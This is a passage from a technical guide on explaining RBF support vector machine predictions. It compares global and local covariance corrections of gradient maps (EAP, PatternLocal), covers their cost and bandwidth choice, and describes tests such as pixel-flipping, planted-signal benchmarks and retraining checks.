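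In the published version, Gjølbye and colleagues also applied PatternLocal to EEG recordings of people imagining movements and judged the explanations physiologically plausible. Nobody knows the true map for such recordings, so this is weaker evidence than the benchmarks.

The benchmark experiments explained neural networks, not SVMs. Nothing in the method rules out using it on an RBF SVM, and the first step would be easier because the SVM's exact gradient can serve as the surrogate. But the size of any improvement for SVMs is unknown.

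### The local correction inside EAP

The function that EAP maximises already contains a local covariance correction, even though EAP applies its correction once in feature space and looks very different from PatternLocal. The derivation below is not in the papers by Zhang and colleagues.

EAP searches for the input x at which

G(x) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄) k(xᵢ, x)

is largest, where f̄ is the mean score of the n training samples. Instead of searching for the peak, one can compute the gradient of G at the sample to be explained. Let K(x) be the average similarity of the training samples to x, and let m(x) be the average of their scores, weighted by similarity to x. Then

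G(x) = K(x) (m(x) − f̄)

Differentiating this product gives two terms. The gradient of m is 2γ times the weighted covariance of the features with the score. The gradient of K is 2γK(x)(μ(x) − x), where μ(x) is the weighted mean of the training samples. Putting these together,

∇G(x) = 2γ K(x) [Cov_h(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + (m(x) − f̄)(μ(x) − x)]

The first term in the brackets is a local covariance correction with h = 1/√(2γ), because the RBF kernel is a Gaussian weight of that width. If the score is linear near x, this term equals the numerator of PatternLocal. The second term points towards the local mean of the data where scores are above average, and away from it where they are below average.

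For the four-centre classifier, with the four centres as training data, the terms are:

| Sample | Local covariance | Drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.239, 0.239) | (−0.103, −0.103) | (0.136, 0.136) |
| (1, −1) | (−0.239, 0.239) | (0.103, −0.103) | (−0.136, 0.136) |
| (2, 2) | (0.051, 0.051) | (−0.720, −0.720) | (−0.669, −0.669) |

At EAP's solution, (1.2, 1.2), the local covariance and the drift cancel exactly. Beyond that point, the drift dominates and their sum has the same misleading signs as a saturated gradient. The local covariance is still positive at (2, 2), so dropping the drift avoids the misleading signs.

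The local covariance and the gradient of the Parzen estimate of Baehrens and colleagues both avoid saturation because they come from a weighted average. The Parzen estimate averages predicted labels, while m(x) averages scores. For the four-centre classifier with σ = 1, the two maps are proportional.

The drawback is that the width of EAP's function comes from the classifier's γ, which is tuned for accuracy, not to capture shared noise. For the three-sensor problem above, scikit-learn's default would be γ = 0.2, which corresponds to h = 1.58. At that width, the suppressor still gets 2/(1 + h²) = 57% as much credit as x₁.

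Computing the covariance with the score using a larger h, while leaving the classifier unchanged, brings back the cancellation between regions. At (1, 1) in the four-centre example, the local covariance for each feature falls from 0.239 with h = 1 to 0.007 with h = 10, a value that sampling error in a real dataset could easily hide. PatternLocal gives 2.14 for each feature at both widths because its surrogate stays local however much of the data the covariance includes.

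## Choosing between a global and a local correction

A covariance correction combines a map with a covariance matrix, and each of the two can be global or local. EAP uses a global version of both, and PatternLocal usually uses a local version of both. The three-sensor example pointed to a mixture, which computes the gradient map at each sample and multiplies it by the covariance matrix of the whole training set:

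a(x) = Σₓ∇f(x)

Each sample has its own map, but the covariance needs to be estimated only once. The mixture also avoids the cancellation that makes the simple covariance Cov(x, f(x)) zero for the four-centre classifier. The covariance matrix of the four centres is the identity, so the correction leaves their gradient maps unchanged.

### What each option costs

Let n be the number of training samples, s the number of support vectors, d the number of features and T the number of updates in EAP's search. The table gives the number of steps, each roughly one multiplication. It leaves out constant factors of two or three and the time to compute exponentials. The last two columns use n = 1,000, s = 400 and d = 30.

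| Option | Set-up | Per map | Set-up, example | Per map, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, no correction | none | sd | 0 | 12,000 |
| EAP, one pattern for the dataset | nsd + Tnd | none | 12 million + 30,000 per update | 0 |
| Global covariance × gradient | nd² | sd + d² | 900,000 | 12,900 |
| Local covariance × gradient | none, once h is fixed | sd + nd | 0 | 42,000 |

For a dataset like this, computing time is a poor reason to prefer one option to another. Explaining all 1,000 training samples takes 12 million steps without a correction, 13.8 million with the global covariance and 42 million with the local one. EAP also takes 42 million if its search runs to Zhang and colleagues' limit of 1,000 updates. An ordinary processor performs about a billion multiplications a second, so efficient code would finish any of these in a fraction of a second, although EAP took about two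 seconds when measured on data of this size.

With many features, computing the covariance matrix takes a lot of time. The global correction has to do this before the first map, so its total computation matches that of the local correction only after nd/(n − d) maps. That is 31 maps in the example and about 2,400 for the EEG trials of Tuckute and colleagues, which have 10,350 samples and 1,920 features. Anyone who needs only a few maps can skip the matrix and compute each feature's covariance with the gradient's output, as PatternLocal does. This takes about nd steps per map, the same as the local correction.

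The global and local corrections also differ in what the user has to store besides the fitted SVM. The global correction needs one d × d matrix, or 900 numbers here, while the local correction needs all 1,000 training samples every time it explains a prediction. Gjølbye and colleagues list this as PatternLocal's main limitation, because a hospital, for example, may be unable to share patients' data along with a classifier.

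### Why the local correction adds only one pass

PatternLocal starts from a linear surrogate, which has to be fitted for most classifiers. An RBF classifier doesn't need this step because its gradient has an exact formula. Fitting 30 slopes and an intercept would require at least 31 scores, or 372,000 steps, about nine times as many as the whole local correction takes with the exact gradient.

A fitted surrogate can also be less accurate. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derives the coefficients that tabular LIME, which divides each feature's range into bins, produces for Gaussian-kernel models. Far from a kernel's centre the model is almost flat, so the coefficients should be small or at least point towards the centre, but they don't always do either.

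Once the gradient w is known, the local correction needs a single pass over the training data. For each training sample xᵢ:

1. Compute the difference u = xᵢ − x and the weight k = exp(−||u||²/(2h²)).
2. Compute the output y = w·u.
3. Add k, ky, ku and kyu to four running totals.

Dividing the last three totals by the total of k gives the weighted means of y, u and yu. The local covariance is the mean of yu minus the product of the means of y and u. Measuring everything from x instead of the origin reduces rounding errors.

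### How many neighbours remain

A weighted average over 1,000 samples may in practice depend on only a few of them. The effective sample size measures this. *Local Inference for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026) defines it for a kernel window as

(Σ kᵢ)² / Σ kᵢ²

If the weights kᵢ sum to 1, the effective sample size is 1/Σ kᵢ². *Filtering with State-Observation Examples via Kernel Monte Carlo Filter* (2013) explains that it equals n when all the weights are equal and becomes small when a few samples dominate.

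For standard Gaussian data, meaning independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, we can work out the effective sample size at the centre. The average of exp(−xⱼ²/(2h²)) over one feature is (1 + 1/h²)^(−1/2). The weight k is a product of d such factors, so its average is (1 + 1/h²)^(−d/2). Squaring k replaces 1/h² with 2/h², so the average of k² is (1 + 2/h²)^(−d/2). The effective share of the samples is therefore about

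(average k)² / (average k²) = [(1 + 2/h²) / (1 + 1/h²)²]^(d/2)

With 30 features and h = 1, this is 0.75¹⁵ = 0.013, which leaves about 13 of 1,000 samples. With h = 3, it is 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, or 860 samples.

The centre is the best case, and with 30 features almost no sample is near it. The squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 30. At squared distance r², the same calculation multiplies the share by exp(−r²/((1 + h²)(2 + h²))):

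| Bandwidth h | Effective samples at the centre | Effective samples at r² = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | a few at most |
| 1.5 | 225 | 26 |
| 2 | 542 | 199 |
| 3 | 860 | 655 |

For h = 1 and r² = 30, the formula gives an effective sample size of 0.09. The minimum possible value is 1, so a result this low means that the few nearest samples hold nearly all the weight.

Small effective samples make the correction noisy. Two unrelated features measured on 13 equally weighted samples typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, by chance. With 860 samples, the typical chance correlation is about 0.03. A correction based on 13 samples can therefore create apparent suppressors as easily as it removes real ones.

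The usual advice is to balance this noise against bias. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) explains that, for local methods in general, a larger neighbourhood has a larger effective sample size and less variance, but includes samples that are less like the one of interest. For a covariance correction, a narrow neighbourhood also hides the shared noise that the correction is supposed to detect. With 30 features, h = 1 therefore gives a high-variance estimate and hides the shared noise.

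When the sample being explained is also a training sample, its own weight is 1, while the other 999 weights add up to only about 0.03 at the centre with h = 1. Away from the centre, its weight pulls the local mean onto the sample, which largely undoes the centring. Leaving the sample out of the local covariance avoids this.

If a few weights dominate, *Ensemble-localized Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to the Ensemble Gaussian Mixture Filter* (2023) suggests moving all the weights slightly towards equality, a compromise between a local and a global covariance. With h = 1, averaging the local weights with uniform ones would raise the effective sample size at the centre from 13 to 51.

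### The cost of choosing a bandwidth

Finding a good h can take far more computation than using it. In the benchmark of Gjølbye and colleagues, training a classifier took 10 to 15 minutes on one core, while the search for explanation settings took 12 to 24 hours on 12 cores for each combination of task and signal strength. The results stopped improving after about 100 to 150 of the 200 settings. For the example with 1,000 samples, trying 200 bandwidths on every sample would take about 6 billion steps, over 400 times as many as the entire global correction.

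Their search relied on true maps, which real data don't have, and this is a bigger difficulty than the computation. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), a related paper on Shapley values, shows how hard it is to choose a width without such maps. It weights training samples by closeness and selects the width with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accurate predictions and penalises flexibility. Strictly, the selection has to be repeated for every set of known features and every prediction. Even a simplified version was slow, so the researchers also tried a fixed width of 0.1. With three features and a linear model, the fixed width did worse than the selected ones on Gaussian data but better on skewed data.

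### When the global covariance fails

The global covariance is wrong when features share noise differently in different parts of the data. For example, suppose someone connects a noise sensor the wrong way round for half of the recordings. Here s and d again stand for a signal and noise, both with variance 1, rather than for counts:

- first region: x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, x₃ = 1
- second region: x₁ = s − d, x₂ = d, x₃ = −1

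The feature x₃ records the sensor's orientation. The score x₁ − x₃x₂ equals s in both regions, but its gradient with respect to x₁ and x₂ is (1, −1) in the first region and (1, 1) in the second.

In the first region, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the gradient gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), so the suppressor x₂ correctly gets no credit. Over the whole dataset, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is zero, because it is 1 in one half and −1 in the other. The global correction therefore gives (2, −1), so the suppressor still gets half as much credit as the informative sensor, compared with equal credit under the raw gradient. In the second region, the global correction gives (2, 1) and the local correction again gives (1, 0).

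If the regions contain different numbers of samples, the global correction is less accurate in the smaller one. With 90% of the samples in the first region, the overall covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 0.8. The global correction then gives (1.2, −0.2) in the first region, which is nearly right, but (2.8, 1.8) in the second. A check that averages over all samples could easily miss the error in the second region.

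A local covariance can still mix the two regions if the bandwidth h is large compared with the distance between them. Suppose the dataset also has 27 unrelated features, so that h = 3 is a reasonable choice for keeping enough neighbours. The regions are only 2 units apart in x₃, so samples from the wrong region get exp(−4/18) ≈ 80% of the weight of comparable samples from the right one. At a sample in the first region with x₁ = x₂ = 0, the local correction still gives x₂ half as much credit as x₁, which is no better than the global correction.

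Computing the distance from x₃ alone works much better. With h = 0.5, samples from the other region get a weight of 0.0003, and samples from the same region all count equally. If each region has 500 samples, the effective sample size is about 500, and the map is (1, 0) apart from sampling error. Since x₃ takes only two values, this amounts to splitting the data into two groups and computing a covariance matrix for each.

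Sometimes the groups have different means but the same noise covariance, as when one EEG headset gives higher readings than another. The global covariance then mixes the difference between headsets with the noise. Subtracting each group's mean before computing a single covariance matrix removes that difference and still uses all the samples.

### When the global covariance is better

When the features share noise in the same way everywhere, the global covariance gives the exact correction, apart from sampling error. This holds for nonlinear classifiers too, as in the three-sensor example.

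The global correction is also steadier because it estimates the covariance from more samples. At the sample (−1, 1, 0) in that example, the gradient's output is s₁ − s₂, so the estimated entry for x₃ is the sample covariance of d and s₁ − s₂. The true covariance is zero, and the estimate from N samples has a standard deviation of √(2/N). With 1,000 samples, the entry for x₃ is typically off by about 0.04, compared with an entry of 1 for x₁. With 13 samples, it is typically off by 0.39, not counting the bias from a narrow neighbourhood.

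The global covariance needs checking even if it works for most samples. Wilming and colleagues studied linear classifiers where both classes had the same covariance, and warned that solutions for that case are unlikely to carry over to nonlinear problems in general.

### The closest available comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare global and local covariance corrections on RBF classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested only a global correction. Gjølbye and colleagues tested a local one, PatternLocal, on neural networks but did not compare it with the global covariance multiplied by each sample's gradient, so their results don't show how much of PatternLocal's advantage comes from using nearby samples.

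The closest evidence comes from conditional Shapley values, which require the likely values of missing features given the known ones. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* compares two ways of estimating these values. One fits a single Gaussian, with one mean and one covariance matrix, to the whole training set. The other averages over training samples, weighted by how closely their known features match those of the sample being explained. The comparison uses simulated data, for which the true Shapley values can be computed, with 2,000 training samples at a time.

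With three features, the single Gaussian was generally best when the data were Gaussian. When the data formed two clusters, the weighted neighbours did better, especially if the clusters were far apart. This held for both a linear model and boosted decision trees.

With ten skewed features and boosted trees, a combination did best. It used weighted neighbours when at most three features were known and the single Gaussian otherwise:

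| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Ignoring dependence between features | 1.182 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Weighted neighbours | 0.307 |
| Combination | 0.199 |

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison that led to similar advice. Methods that assume a distribution gave the most accurate values when the assumption was nearly right. Methods that weight neighbours work less well when many features have to match, because few samples are similar in all of them.

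These results support using a global covariance by default and matching on only a few features when a local one is necessary. The evidence is indirect, since the classifiers and explanations were both different. A very wide neighbourhood makes the neighbour-based Shapley values ignore dependence altogether, but it only turns a local covariance correction into the global one, so choosing too large an h is a less serious mistake here.

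### A decision procedure

The following procedure starts with the simplest option and adds locality only where the data call for it:

1. **Decide what the map is for.** To predict what happens if an input changes or a sensor fails, use the raw gradient. To locate information about the class, continue.
2. **Check whether one map is enough.** If the gradients point in nearly the same direction at all samples, use Cov(x, f(x)). If they don't but the aim is only to list relevant features for the whole dataset, try EAP from several starting points.
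3. **Otherwise, multiply each sample's gradient by the global covariance.** For saturated samples, differentiate log(P/N) instead of the score, which uses the same kernel values.
4. **Look for groups with different noise.** Recording sessions, machines and clusters of samples are good candidates. The two classes are not, because splitting by class removes much of the signal. Correct the same gradients with each group's own covariance and compare the maps with those from step 3. Repeat this with random groups of the same sizes to see how much the maps differ by chance.
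5. **Use group covariances if the real groups differ clearly more than the random ones.** About 100 samples per group is a reasonable minimum, since chance correlations are then around 0.1. This is a rule of thumb, not a published threshold.
6. **Use a local covariance if the noise changes gradually.** Compute distances only from the features that the noise seems to depend on, such as the time of recording. Choose h so that the effective sample size is at least 100 for most samples, and compare the maps at half and double that width.
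7. **If no width gives stable maps, return to the global covariance.** State that some suppressors may still receive credit.

In the reversed-sensor example, step 4 would easily reveal the problem. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.71 in one region and −0.71 in the other, while random groups of 500 would have correlations between about −0.1 and 0.1.

Several signs suggest that a local correction has gone wrong:

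- One training sample holds a large part of the total weight, or the effective sample size is below about 30.
- The local map is almost the same as the raw gradient, but the global correction changes the gradient considerably. The neighbourhood is probably too narrow to contain the shared noise.
- The most important features change when h doubles.
- The variance of the gradient's output in the neighbourhood is close to zero, so dividing by it makes the map very large.
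- The sample is far from all the training data. The gradient and the local covariance are then both unreliable.

If the local and global maps are almost identical at every sample, the global correction is the better choice because it has no bandwidth to justify. The similarity does not indicate an error.

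## Testing a map before relying on it

A plausible-looking map may result from a coding error, depend on a few training samples or show something other than what its reader wants to know, even if the classifier is accurate. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that a model's predictive performance does not by itself determine the quality of its explanations. The tests below start with the one that takes the least effort.

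### Checking the arithmetic

To check a gradient map, move one feature up and down by a small step δ and compute

[f(xⱼ + δ) − f(xⱼ − δ)] / 2δ

with the other features held fixed. Stepping both ways is much more accurate than stepping one way. At (1, 1) in the four-centre classifier, the exact derivative is 0.2340. A single upward step of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.174, while steps of 0.1 in both directions give 0.2344. Extremely small steps cause rounding errors, so a δ of about 0.00001 is a sensible choice for standardised features.

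The scores should come from the library that trained the classifier, because a mistake in one's own code could otherwise affect both sides of the comparison. The cause of an error is often clear from its pattern. If the map is off by the same factor for every feature, a constant such as 2γ is probably missing. If the factor for each feature equals that feature's standard deviation, the code has not converted the map back to original units.

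For methods that divide a score, such as integrated gradients, the shares should add up to the right total. Covariance corrections have a similar check, which follows from their definition. When λ = 0, the entries of a PatternLocal map, each multiplied by the surrogate's slope for that feature, must add up to 1. At (1, 1) in the four-centre example, both slopes are 0.234 and both entries are 2.14, so the total is 2 × 0.234 × 2.14 = 1.00.

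These checks find mistakes in the code, not in the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method designed to make its shares add up to the score passes the sum test trivially. At (1, 1), the shares (0.374, 0.374), (0.748, 0) and even (10, −9.252) all add up to the score of 0.748.

### Removing features in order

Pixel-flipping tests whether the features that a map ranks highly affect the prediction. Bley and colleagues removed features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. After each removal, they recorded +1 if the prediction was unchanged and −1 if it had flipped, so a lower average is better.

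Pixel-flipping measures agreement with the classifier, so it can favour maps that assign importance to a suppressor variable. Wilming and colleagues show this by treating the test as an explanation method. They remove a feature from a linear classifier by setting its weight to zero and measure the rise in mean squared error. For a suppressor, the rise is α²c²s₁², where α is the informative feature's weight, s₁ is the standard deviation of its noise and c is the correlation between the noise in the two features. The rise is positive whenever the noise is correlated. In the two-sensor example, where the classifier x₁ − x₂ makes no errors, removing the noise sensor x₂ raises the squared error to 4 and removing x₁ raises it to 5.

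This can favor the wrong map, at least for a reader who wants to locate class information. The sample (1, 2) has a score of −1. Replacing x₂ with its mean, 0, changes the score to 1 and flips the prediction. Replacing x₁ instead gives −2, which leaves the prediction unchanged. A map therefore does better on this sample if it ranks the noise sensor, x₂, first.

The outcome also depends on the replacement value. Instead of the mean, one can use a value from a training sample that matches in the remaining feature. Every training sample with x₁ = 1 has x₂ = 2, so this puts the original value of x₂ back and nothing flips. The table shows the average record over the four samples after one removal:

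| Replacement | Gradient × input | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the feature | −1 | 0 |
| Value from a matching sample | 0.5 | 0 |

When the replacement is the mean, gradient × input gets the best possible result, even though it ranks the noise sensor first for two of the four samples. When the replacement is a matching value, the activation pattern does best. Bley and colleagues used matching values drawn from a smooth distribution fitted to the data.

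### Choosing the replacement

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same dependence on a much larger scale. They tested more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They also proved that the optimal method depends on the replacement for linear models. Gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods when the replacement is zero, while the plain gradient is optimal when the replacement adds uniform noise. This is because setting a feature to zero changes a linear score by weight times value, while adding noise changes it by weight times noise, which doesn't depend on the feature's value.

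More realistic replacements have a drawback too, because they can hide the classifier's use of a feature. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model used to fill in the background would add more snow, so removing the background would appear to have no effect. In the two-sensor example, matching values hide the classifier's use of x₂ for the same reason.

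*Smaller is Better* (2025) uses a test called ROAD, which replaces removed feature values with linear estimates plus noise. It contrasts ROAD with ROAR, which retrains the model after each removal. Retraining shows how much information the remaining features contain, but the result describes a new classifier rather than the one being explained.

The choice of measure, like the choice of replacement, can change which explanation scores better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The first is the drop in score when the top features are removed, and the second is the drop when only those features are kept. The third is the squared error when the map is used to predict how the score will respond to a set of changes. Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations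 in opposite orders. The researchers argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure.

If the purpose of the test is to prepare for a sensor failure, each removed feature should be replaced with the value a failed sensor would report. If the purpose doesn't determine the replacement, it is best to choose one in advance and repeat the test with another. *MambaLIFT* (2026) does this for images, with the mean colour as the main replacement and blurred pixels as the second. It also removes features in reverse order, starting with the least important, because if the ranking is good, the model's output should barely change while only unimportant features are missing.

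### Inputs far from the data

Replacing features can create samples unlike any in the training data, and training doesn't determine how a classifier should treat them. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, give an example with samples along two lines, x₂ ≈ −1 and x₂ ≈ 1. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on both lines but draw different boundaries in the gap between the lines, so an explanation based on points in the gap is arbitrary. Their method, SLISE, avoids such points by fitting its surrogate model only to real samples.

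The score of an RBF classifier approaches the offset b far from all the support vectors, so the sign of b alone decides the class there. In the four-centre classifier, replacing x₁ = 1 with 5 in the sample (1, 1) leaves a score of 0.0003 + b. The prediction stays positive with b = 0.2 and flips with b = −0.2. For the sample (1, −1), the prediction flips with b = 0.2 and stays negative with b = −0.2. Both offsets fit the training data equally well and give identical gradient maps, so these flips are not evidence of a map's quality.

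With more features, the similarities can become negligible partway through the test. With 30 independent standardised features and γ = 1/30, the squared distance between two samples is typically about 60, which gives a similarity of 0.14. Setting 15 of one sample's features to 5 raises the typical squared distance to 420 and reduces the similarity to less than one millionth. After that, the order in which the other features are removed hardly matters. Replacing features with their mean avoids such extreme distances but can still produce combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the two-sensor data.

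Picard and colleagues detect unusual inputs by their distance to the nearest training sample in the network's internal representation. An RBF classifier has an exact equivalent, because the squared distance between two samples in feature space is 2 − 2k, where k is their kernel value. One can therefore record the highest kernel value between the altered sample and any training sample. If this value is lower than the corresponding value for nearly all real held-out samples, the rest of the pixel-flipping curve is unreliable.

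This problem is worse for insertion, which starts with every feature replaced and restores them in order of importance. Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave more stable rankings than removal, but that about 80% of its score came from inputs far from the data.

### Planting a known signal

Pixel-flipping can't show whether a map highlights the class information, because nobody knows the correct map for real data. One solution is to create data whose correct map is known. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform for such tests. Users receive training data and a trained model, and upload their explanation method's code. The platform runs the code on hidden test data and compares the resulting maps with the features that were made to differ between the classes.

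EXACT tests explanation methods on its own models, so it does not directly test a user's SVM. But the same procedure works with one's own data:

1. Subtract each class's mean from its samples, then shuffle the class labels. The features keep their correlations but no longer carry class information.
2. Choose a few features and add a signal to them, positive for one class and negative for the other.
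3. Retrain the classifier with the usual tuning, and check that it predicts well on new samples. In their study of whitening, Clark and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy.
4. Compute the maps for held-out samples and measure how much importance falls outside the chosen features.
5. Repeat with other features and other shuffles.

Any feature that shares noise with a chosen feature can act as a suppressor, as in the two-sensor example. A test for a nonlinear classifier can give two features independent random signs and let the product of the signs determine the class. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) varies the correlation between features and the strength of such interactions separately, so that readers can see which one causes a method to fail.

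EXACT uses three measures, two of which suit tabular data. Precision is the fraction of the top k features that are correct, where k is the number of planted features. Importance mass accuracy is the fraction of the total importance that falls on planted features. (The third, earth mover's distance, needs features with positions, such as pixels.) For the three-sensor example at (−1, 1, 0), where x₁ and x₂ carry the signal, the results are:

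| Map | Values | Precision | Importance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (1, −1, −2) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Local correction, h = 3 | (1, −1, −0.2) | 1 | 0.91 |
| Global correction | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

A random map would average 0.67 on both measures, so the raw gradient does worse than chance. The test should therefore always include random maps. Precision alone would not reveal the credit that the local correction still gives x₃.

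A classifier may use only some of the planted features, and a map that shows this is not wrong. Precision penalises such a map, but importance mass accuracy does not. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) similarly warns that if a model uses only one of two correlated features, a map that credits only that feature is legitimate.

A user can also choose the bandwidth h of a local correction with planted data, by tuning h on some planted datasets and measuring the result on others. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned PatternLocal on images with known answers, which real data lack. The noise in planted data is realistic, but the form of the signal is a guess, so the chosen h may not suit the real signal.

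The known answer used to test a map depends on the map's purpose. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines it by the model's behaviour instead of the class information. In the paper's tabular test, a neural network classifies samples with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in the network's output when that feature falls by one step. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the gradient scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

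The gradient leads because the change over one small step is almost exactly the derivative times 0.01. This is a good test for a map of sensitivities. A covariance correction would fail this test whenever it correctly removed a suppressor, so the correction needs a test like EXACT's.

### Retraining and changing the settings

A map that passes these tests may still depend on which samples were in the training set. One can check this by training the classifier on about 50 random halves of the data, explaining the same held-out samples each time, and recording each feature's average importance, its standard deviation and how often its sign changes. Halves work better than resampling with replacement, which duplicates samples and so gives some of them artificial neighbours at distance zero in a local covariance.

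A map can change between training runs and still be correct. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and both have variance 1. One training run may give the weights (1, 0) and another (0, 1), and each weight map correctly describes its own classifier. The activation pattern is (1, 1) in both cases because it shows which features carry the information, regardless of which copy the classifier uses. When several features are strongly correlated, it helps to add up their importance before comparing runs.

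Changing γ is a separate check. Only values that give similar accuracy after retuning C are worth trying, since nobody would choose the other classifiers. In the four-centre example, the SVM's coefficients stay the same for every γ when C = 1, so any change in the map comes from the kernel. At (1.1, 1.1), doubling γ from 0.5 to 1 changes the gradient from (0.117, 0.117) to (−0.144, −0.144). The prediction is the same, but the peak of the score has moved from 1.2 to 1.03 along each axis, so the sample now lies beyond it. The gradient of g, the unsaturated version of the score, barely changes, from (1.95, 1.95) to (2.00, 2.00). A gradient whose sign reverses when γ changes is therefore a reason to suspect saturation.

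The relative importance of the features can vary with γ even when no sign changes. At (0.2, 1), the score is about 8 times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ with γ = 0.25, 15 times with γ = 0.5, and 65 times with γ = 1. The feature x₁ ranks first at all three values, so the ranking is safe to report here, but the ratio varies too much to report.

The bandwidth h of a local correction should be varied in the same way. A steady trend in the map as h grows, like the suppressor's shrinking credit in the three-sensor example, suggests that the narrower neighbourhoods hide shared noise. If the values instead change erratically with h, and also vary between random halves of the data at a fixed h, the neighbourhoods probably contain too few samples.

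A map that stays stable when the classifier is retrained does not necessarily explain the classifier. An edge filter gives the same map of an image however often the classifier is retrained, because it doesn't use the classifier. Picard and colleagues mention an older check for this problem, which is to train on random labels and see whether the maps change. This check is especially useful for covariance corrections, because multiplying by the covariance matrix gives more weight to features with a lot of shared variance, whatever the classifier has learned. If the maps from random labels resemble the real ones, most of the pattern comes from the covariance matrix.

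### What would settle the iris disagreement

The iris comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows why the choice of test matters. EAP gave sepal length an importance of 0.50, while the other three methods gave it less than 0.08. The scores alone are not enough to determine which importance is right, because sepal length differs between the species but the classifier may hardly use it.

A calculation that is not in their paper shows that a classifier can use a feature differently from what the class averages suggest. On average, virginica sepals are 0.65 cm longer than versicolor sepals. But within each species, flowers with larger petals also tend to have longer sepals. A linear prediction from the species' differences in the other three measurements would make virginica sepals 1.02 cm longer, which is 0.37 cm more than the actual difference. A linear discriminant fitted to the same 100 flowers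 therefore gives sepal length a negative weight, so that longer sepals count towards versicolor.

One could test whether the SVM uses sepal length by replacing each flower's value with that of a flower with similar petals and counting how many predictions change. If few do, the low scores describe the classifier correctly. Retraining without sepal length tests whether a classifier needs it, which is a slightly different question.

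Testing EAP requires data in which we know which features carry class information. Subtracting each species' mean sepal length from the sepal lengths of its flowers removes the average difference between species but keeps the correlations within them. Sepal length then becomes a suppressor, and its weight in the linear discriminant grows to 2.8 times its previous size. If EAP locates class information, the value it assigns to sepal length should fall to nearly zero after retraining. The comparison must use the unrescaled maps.
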